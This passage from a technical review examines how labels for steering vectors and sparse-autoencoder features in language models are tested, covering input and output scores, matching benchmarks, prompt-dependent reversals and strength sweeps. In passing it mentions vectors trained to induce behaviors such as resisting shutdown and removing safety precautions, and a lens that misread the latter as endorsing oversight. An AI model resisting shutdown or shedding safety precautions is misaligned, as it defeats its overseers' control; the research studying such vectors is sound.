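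Under any of these protocols, scoring a label on the same prompts used to write it inflates the score. If a vector adds medical terms to every answer and all the labelling prompts are about cooking, the label might be "health advice about food". That label fits the cooking answers but would mislead a reader about the vector's effect on a prompt about tax law. Trying many steering strengths and reporting the one at which the label fits best also inflates the score, so an experimenter who does this should confirm the result on prompts that weren't used to choose the strength.

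### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* uses the 20 highest-scoring tokens in a feature's vocabulary projection as its label, and compares this list with both the feature's inputs and its effects. For the input score, the researchers collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and take the most activating token from each:

input score = share of these tokens that appear in the list

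For the output score, they run the model on the prompt "In my experience," with and without steering. They look at the listed token that the model ranks highest. If this token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

output score = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

One feature at layer 8 had a list of forms of "primary", an input score of 0.822, but an output score of only 0.000005. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". At medium strength, it wrote about a teacher. The researchers counted this as no effect, although the label "words associated with primary school" would fit both texts. A feature at layer 22 had a list of forms of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. At a suitable strength, it made the model write about a girl with messy hair. "Hair" describes the effect of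 adding this feature well, but not the inputs that activate it.

The researchers scored 6,800 randomly chosen features from two Gemma-2 models. Most had at most one high score. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both. The few features with two high scores often made the model produce words that commonly accompany the top token instead of the token itself. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write about "lenses".

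The output score tests whether a feature's vocabulary label correctly describes its effect, so a feature with a low score can still have an effect. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the score multiplies even the 1,000th-ranked token's probability by 0.996, so it is almost entirely the change in one token's probability on one prompt. A feature that makes the model write more formally could change every sentence and still score close to zero.

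### Choosing a direction by its label

The *AXBENCH* benchmark shows what can happen when someone picks a direction because of its label. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. They steered the model with this feature while it answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the judge's three ratings, each 0, 1 or 2, for concept (c), instruction (i) and fluency (f):

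overall score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 points scores 0 rather than its ordinary average of 1.33. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half, which avoids the strength problem described above.

The table gives results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The last two rows come from a rerun in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, with and without features whose output score was below 0.1.

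| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Rerun, all labelled SAE features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, only features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The model scores above 1 when the prompt asks for these concepts, so it can express them while following instructions. Steering with the feature that has the right label scores far lower, and picking the feature whose activity best detects the concept does not help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* similarly found that some random selections that included lower-ranked features steered better than the features ranked highest by activity.

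These scores cannot be converted into label accuracy, because an answer that never mentions the concept and an answer that is full of it but barely readable both score near zero, even though the label was right about the effect in the second case. Testing the label would require comparing the concept score alone with that of an unsteered answer.

Filtering by output score helps, but probably by less than the two- to threefold improvement the researchers report, which is relative to the scores published by Wu and colleagues. Relative to the researchers' own unfiltered rerun, scores improve by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher than the published ones because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features fail the test, so the filtered average seems to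 cover an easier set of concepts than the averages for the other methods. Filtering is still useful for someone with a list of labelled directions, because a single run of the model can flag many labels that describe only inputs.

### Labels written from inputs and labels written from outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared labels from different sources in one matching test. A language model wrote three descriptions of each feature. The input-based description came from texts that activate the feature. The two output-based descriptions came from the feature's vocabulary projection and from the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature on 32 random passages. They also joined the three descriptions into one long label.

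A description of a feature based on the text that activates it can differ considerably from one based on steered text. One feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Only the two descriptions together suggest that the feature promotes expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

To test a label, the researchers steered the model with the labelled feature and with two randomly chosen ones. They generated 12 short texts per feature, using three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths. A judge then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label, where random guessing would be correct 33.3 percent of the time. The researchers set the strengths by KL divergence so that the judge could not simply pick the most heavily disturbed set. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with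 margins of error of about 2 to 3 points.

| Features | Activating texts | Vocabulary projection | Changed tokens | All three joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, SAE on the residual stream | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B, SAE on the perceptrons | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, SAE on the residual stream | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 44.6 |

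Correct guesses inflate these scores. If the judge recognizes the right set for a share k of the features and guesses on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/3. In the first row, k is about 24 percent for activating texts, 35 percent for vocabulary projection and 50 percent for the joined label. For perceptron features labelled from activating texts, k is only about 3 percent.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that output-based labels predict effects better than input-based ones for every model and feature type. But in their results for Llama's residual-stream features, the input-based labels beat vocabulary projection by 7.6 points and matched the changed tokens. Vocabulary projection's advantage in the second row is also within the margin of error. Output-based labels are clearly better for Gemma's residual-stream features and for Llama's neurons, but by less than 10 points.

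The joined label does best in three of the four rows, perhaps partly because it gives the judge more to match. If it mentions politics, weekdays and shipping and the steered texts are about shipping, the judge will choose correctly even though two-thirds of the label is wrong. The test is also lenient because the decoys come from random features and need not resemble the labelled one. The researchers also did not distinguish concepts that a feature promotes from concepts that it suppresses, so a label that names the right subject can be matched correctly even if it would lead a reader to predict the wrong direction of change.

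### Writing the label from steered text

An experimenter can also find a vector's effect by running the model on a set of prompts with and without the vector and having a judge describe what changed. This method needs no dictionary, inserted placeholder or trained verbalizer. It works for any vector at the strength a user intends to apply, and it accounts for everything the later layers do. It can uncover side effects if the judge is told to report all differences and is not told which one to expect.

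A description written this way summarizes the outputs the judge has read, and becomes a prediction only when someone applies it to other prompts. Testing it on other prompts matters partly because a judge can find a pattern where there is none. Suppose a vector has no effect and the two sets of answers differ only through random word choice. The judge considers 50 possible differences, such as length, formality and the use of lists, and each is equally likely to point either way on any prompt. With five prompts, the chance that a given difference points the same way every time is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, so the judge would find about three consistent differences on average. With ten prompts, the expected number falls to about 0.1, but new prompts are still needed to show whether a real effect extends to other subjects.

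Steering Vector Dissection follows this rule by scoring its labels on new instructions. The rule is harder to follow when a label is revised repeatedly. The post *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes an agent that can steer Gemma-2-2B with an SAE feature, read the result, score a draft label and revise it. Each revision fits the label to the examples used to score it, so a fair final score requires examples the agent has never used. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and evaluated all the explanations, and it may favor its own way of describing things.

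A steering run at one strength can confirm a label only for that strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found features whose labels stop fitting at other strengths.

### Several methods on the same steering vectors

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) applied several methods to the same steering vectors in Qwen3.6-27B. Their own method, MAEM, is a copy of the model that receives a direction and writes texts that activate it. They trained the copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the original model's activations on its text had a high cosine similarity with the direction. MAEM produces a set of examples rather than a description, and strictly speaking these show when the direction is active.

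The experiments use two groups of vectors, differences of means for 334 concepts from *AXBENCH* and vectors trained on pairs of statements to induce 119 behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read what a method produced for a vector and chose which of ten candidates it matched. For the differences of means, the nine wrong candidates were concepts of the same genre as the right one. For the behaviors, the candidates were the right behavior, four others and the opposites of all five, so a method that got the subject right but the sign wrong could fail.

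| What the judge read | Differences of means | Trained behavior vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Eight texts by MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Eight descriptions by a natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Summary of the top ten Jacobian-lens tokens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Eight most activating passages from a text collection | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Eight texts by the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Eight new texts that express the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

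Chance is 10 percent. The differences between MAEM and the autoencoder are not statistically significant, but both did significantly better than the Jacobian lens and the text search. As a control, the judge also read MAEM's texts for a different vector and almost never chose the target concept, so the texts contain information specific to their vectors. The comparison omits SAE features, ordinary vocabulary projection and prompts that ask the untrained model for a vector's meaning.

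The correct answer in this test is the concept behind the vector's source texts, which the results show can differ from the vector's effect. A judge could identify the source concept from MAEM's texts for 95.8 percent of the difference-of-means vectors, but from the steered texts for only 85.6 percent. So for at least one vector in ten, the judge could identify the source from MAEM's texts but not from the steered texts. For 128 concepts related to computer code, the figures were 69.5 and 44.5 percent.

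The steered texts may understate the vectors' effects. The model wrote them from an empty prompt, and doubling the steering strength raised identification of the 334 concepts to 88.9 percent. But the judge also benefited from reading eight texts together. With only one steered text, it was right 71.0 percent of the time, which is closer to what a user would experience on a single prompt.

Some of the errors would matter in practice. The Jacobian lens translated a vector for wanting to remove safety precautions into tokens such as "freedom" and "restrictions", and the judge identified the concept as endorsing oversight. For a vector for structured lists, all 64 of MAEM's texts were lists of political items, and the judge chose a concept that matched the political content instead of the list format.

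The following table collects the available results. "Input" and "output" refer to how the researchers obtained the label.

| Source | Model and direction | Test | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, neurons | Swap neurons chosen by label and check the answer | Random neurons | About the same as chance, except for numbers |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, SAE features | Match label to steered text | 33% | Input 35–72%, output 37–72%, joined 50–75% |
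| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | Match label to steered text | 33% | Input 37%, output 44–46%, joined 45% |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, SAE features chosen by label | Rate steered text for concept, instruction and fluency | None given | 0.14–0.19 out of 2 |
| De Schamphelaere and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, difference-of-means vectors | Match a method's output to the source concept | 10% | 61–96% |
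| De Schamphelaere and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, trained steering vectors | Match a method's output to the source concept | 10% | 51–86% |

Only the results from De Schamphelaere and colleagues concern steering vectors proper, and they measure how well a method identifies the source. The tests against a model's output all concern neurons or SAE features. Testing steering vectors this way would take little more work, since the researchers already have 64 steered texts for each vector and the output of every method. A judge could read one method's output and choose the matching set of steered texts from ten sets, one for each of ten vectors, including a vector with the opposite effect.

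## How the effect varies with prompt and steering strength

A label that passes a matching test can still be wrong on many individual prompts, because the later layers respond differently to different activations. Increasing the steering strength can also change what kind of text the model writes.

### Prompts on which the effect is reversed

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were by their own account the first to analyze how much steering varies from one prompt to the next. They made difference-of-means vectors from 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a persona or an attitude, and added the vectors at the last token in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question they computed

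m = score of the answer that shows the behavior − score of the other answer

at seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5, and fitted a straight line through the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question. Every dataset contained some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had them.

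In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement in Llama on 36 datasets, but compared m with and without the vector at a multiplier of 1. Steering lowered m on about one-third of all test questions. The share ranged from 3 percent in the most reliable dataset to 50 percent in the least reliable.

As an invented example of such reversals, suppose a vector labeled "more agreeable" raises m by 2 on 60 of 100 prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 40. The average change is (60 × 2 − 40 × 1) / 100 = +0.8, so the label is right on average, but a reader who uses it to predict a rise on every prompt is wrong on 40 of them. If the agreeable answer is "Yes" on the 60 prompts and "No" on the 40, the label "moves the answer toward 'Yes'" would be right on all 100.

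Tan and colleagues found weaker versions of this pattern in real vectors. Although they had randomized which letter stood for the behavior, their corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and their self-awareness vector worked better when the matching answer was A. In the persona datasets, "Yes" was usually easier to steer toward than "No". These preferences explain much of the variation between questions in some datasets but leave most of it unexplained in others. A label that mentions the answer format would therefore prevent only some of the wrong predictions.

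Steering can slightly lower or raise m without changing the answer. If the model chooses between two answers and m is 3, the answer that shows the behavior has a probability of 95 percent. If steering lowers m to 2, the probability is still 88 percent, so a reader who predicted no change in the chosen answer would usually be right. The share of reversed prompts measures how often a label names the wrong direction of change, not how often its reader would mispredict the text.

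Tan and colleagues also changed the instructions around the questions, for example by adding a system prompt that encourages the behavior and a user message that discourages it. Datasets that were steerable in the original setting usually remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the vectors worked less well on average. They transferred somewhat better between settings in which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, which limits their use for steering a model toward something it does not normally do.

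### Predicting which vectors are reliable

Someone who has the texts used to make a vector can estimate its reliability before steering. If dᵢ is the activation difference for the i-th pair of texts, and v the average of these differences, their agreement is

agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

Suppose one dataset gives the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), and another gives (1, 3) and (1, −3). The two steering vectors have the same direction because both averages point along the first coordinate. But the agreement, measured as the cosine similarity between each difference and the average, is 0.95 in the first dataset and only 0.32 in the second, where each pair of texts differs mainly along the second coordinate.

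In the experiments of Braun and colleagues, average effects were larger and fewer prompts were reversed in datasets with higher agreement, and also in datasets whose positive and negative activations overlapped less along v. Collecting more texts would probably not have helped the unreliable datasets, because vectors made from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples were already almost identical, with cosines above 0.99. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that adding a fixed vector is too simple an operation for behaviors that the model does not represent along a single direction.

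*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extends the comparison to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Besides agreement, it tests a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the positive and negative activations. The table gives the range of correlations with steerability across the six models.

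| Measure of the training activations | Correlation with steerability |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Agreement of the differences | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| How easily random projections separate the two sets | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Number of dimensions in which the differences vary | 0.16 to 0.39 |

The correlations for the first two measures stayed at 0.65 or above when the researchers controlled for differences between datasets or between layers. Vector length may explain part of the relationship. In the small example, all four differences are equally long, but the agreeing pair averages to a vector of length 3 and the disagreeing pair to one of length 1. At the same multiplier, the shorter vector moves the activations only a third as far, so its slope would be smaller even if its direction were just as good. Length cannot easily explain why Braun and colleagues found fewer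 reversed prompts, because to first order a longer vector changes the size of an effect and not its sign. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured only the slope of the average, not how many prompts reversed.

They also built artificial activations with a known true direction for the concept. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely v matched that direction. A low ratio is therefore a reason to doubt that a vector represents the concept it is named after. But the simulation assumes that the concept has a single true direction, which is doubtful for the least steerable behaviors.

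Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship when they made vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 rate the steered answers. The size of the difference between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with how strongly the answers showed the behavior. This does not directly contradict the other results, because a large average difference can occur with either high or low agreement. But their ratings were of free text, while the studies that found good predictors scored only the choice between two answers. Nobody has yet shown that agreement predicts reliability when the model writes whole paragraphs.

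### From one strength to another

Bas and Novak steered with coefficients from 1 to 20. For most behaviors, the rating for the intended trait rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient, then fell, though a few formatting habits benefited from stronger steering. Ratings for coherence and relevance fell throughout this range. So for most of these vectors, "more of the trait" is a correct prediction only up to some strength, which differs between vectors.

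Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for changes in both the content and the quality of the text. Each column of their steering grid is a different coefficient, and each row is a different addition to the activations, which can be a single SAE feature, several features together, or random directions that disturb the activations by the same amount. Researchers usually check a feature's label by adding the feature at one typical strength, which covers a single cell of this grid.

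Their main example is a feature at layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because it is most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". They added the feature at every token while the model answered each of eight questions about its own nature 12 times.

| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
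| Answers that an automatic check flags as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Steering at −500 reduces disclaimers, as expected when subtracting a disclaimer feature, so someone who tested only that strength would consider the label confirmed. At +500, disclaimers become much rarer, although the label implies they should become more common. The model starts to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", and words typical of introspection rise from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words.

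Most of the answers at +500 were also damaged. Only 12 of 96 had a varied vocabulary and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The automatic check missed the damage because the model repeated whole phrases rather than single words.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen regard a feature of Gemma-2-2B-it with a similar label as the cleaner case. At a coefficient of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2 to 61.1 percent, the share written in a collective "we" rose from 5.6 to 100 percent, and almost nine in ten answers were intact. The text is cleaner than in Qwen, but the evidence against the label is weaker, because subtracting the feature reduced disclaimers, as the label implies. The label's only fault is that it omits the "we". The "we" did not simply replace the disclaimers, since 61.1 percent of the answers contained both.

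How often features change form in this way is unknown. The researchers closely examined two other Qwen features. One, labelled "humans creating art", made philosophical words steadily more common up to a coefficient of +500, then slightly less common at +1000. The other seemed to change form at +1000, but 88.9 percent of its answers there were word loops or nonsense. The researchers then generated 12,000 texts to screen the 50 features most specific to the model's introspective answers for such changes. Their rule flagged one feature, which they rejected after reading the text.

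This does not show that changes of form are rare. The rule also failed to flag the disclaimer feature, partly because it rejects text to which the unsteered model assigns very low probability, and a real change of style produces such text. In Qwen, coefficients large enough to change the style also damage the answers, so the screen was unlikely to find a clean case. For these reasons, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not estimate how often changes of form occur. They suggest repeating the sweep in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, where text stays varied over a wider range of coefficients when a single feature is steered.

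### Adding several features at once

The rows of the grid matter for steering vectors because these vectors usually mix many features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the disclaimer feature and two others, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. Subtracting any one of them at −500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. When they subtracted all three, the model sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations equally. Five other sets of three features never produced the codes in 360 answers, although they damaged the text in other ways.

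Someone who knew only the three labels would not have predicted a recipe full of codes. Some of the difference is due to steering strength, since three features together move the activation further than one. With the philosophy feature alone at matching strength, the codes appeared in 1 of 90 answers, and the margins of error for 1 in 90 and 7 in 72 overlap slightly. In Llama, where the researchers measured broken text instead of codes, subtracting a single feature at matching strength broke the text about as much as subtracting three. Correct labels for individual features can therefore fail to describe their combined effect, but the greater strength may explain this as much as the combination does.

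### Why one steering run cannot validate a label

When the result of a steering run fits a label, it supports the label only for that prompt and strength. Suppose a vector has the reverse effect on one-third of prompts, the average that Braun and colleagues found. A test on one randomly chosen prompt will still agree with the label two times out of three. Testing ten random prompts would reveal at least one reversal 98 percent of the time, but only 26 percent of the time if the vector reverses on 3 percent of prompts.

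Testing more prompts at one steering strength does not show what the vector does at other strengths. The 96 answers at −500 in the Qwen experiment supported a wrong prediction for +500, and 960 answers at −500 would have supported the same one. An experimenter has to vary both prompt and strength, include negative coefficients, and check at each strength whether the text is still coherent.

### Steering at the size of natural changes

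A label based on a direction's activity in ordinary text describes the direction at the strengths it reaches there. Steering often uses much greater strengths, as Conmy and Nanda did with their anger feature. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether function vectors still work when they are no larger than the changes that occur naturally in a model's activations.

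The tests covered two cases in which steering works well, putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. Each test started from a prompt whose worked examples had shuffled answers, which hides the task. The natural change is the distance between the last-token activations of this prompt and the same prompt with correct answers. The function vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

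The researchers measured how much each intervention favored the right answer over an alternative. They scaled the effects so that replacing the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and all later layers, had an effect of 1.

| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at the strength chosen for steering | 0.544 | 0.824 |
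| Function vector shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |

At their natural size, the vectors have almost no effect. In Qwen, this is expected if the effect grows in proportion to the vector's length, since 0.544 divided by 77 is about 0.007. In Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, about twice the measured value. Neither result suggests that the direction has a different effect when the vector is short, so a label drawn from natural activity could still name the right effect. However, the natural texts provide no evidence about what happens at 77 times the size, where higher-order terms may dominate.

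The last row of the table is a more direct problem for such labels. Inserting the activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer did not make the model give the past tense, even though that activation occurs just before the model performs the task and could reasonably be described as "about to give the past tense". However, the replacement covered only the last token, so later layers could still use information from the shuffled examples at earlier positions.

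Shih and colleagues also tried four other vectors of the same length as the function vector. In Llama, none had much of the intended effect. In Qwen, three favored the past tense slightly more than the model's own function vector did, with effects of 0.612 to 0.665, while a random direction reached 0.175. One of the three was the function vector for a different task, and a reader who knew only that task's name would not have predicted past-tense verbs. The researchers selected one strongly steerable case per model, so their results do not show how common these effects are.

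### A label that includes its conditions

A more useful label would give the effect together with the prompts, the layer and the range of strengths for which someone has observed it. For the Gemma feature, it could read as follows:

- **Effect:** The model writes as "we" (36 of 36 answers, compared with 2 of 36 without steering). Disclaimers become less common (22 of 36, compared with 35 of 36).
- **Prompts:** Three open questions about what interests the model.
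- **Place:** Layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, at every token.
- **Strength:** −200 times the feature's direction at length 1. At −400 and +400, the answers lose about half or more of their variety.

The label should give the steering strength in a unit that readers can compare between models. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, the average activation has a length of about 1,577 in Qwen and 35 in Llama, so a coefficient of 10 is less than 1 percent of that length in Qwen and 29 percent in Llama. The label should also give the share of prompts that show the effect, because readers can make better predictions from "raises agreement on 60 of 100 prompts and lowers it on 40" than from "raises agreement".

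A description can sometimes give one rule instead of a long list of conditions. Shih and colleagues trained a model to keep track of a puzzle by writing down its state after every move. They then edited the activation at a written state so that it represented a different state, without changing the visible text. The rule "continues as if the puzzle were in the other state" implies a different next step for each move. It held in 80 percent of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent for random edits. The edit depended on the current state, so it was not a single fixed vector. The researchers could state the rule because they had designed the puzzle. For a vector of unknown origin, an experimenter would first have to find the rule by comparing many prompts.
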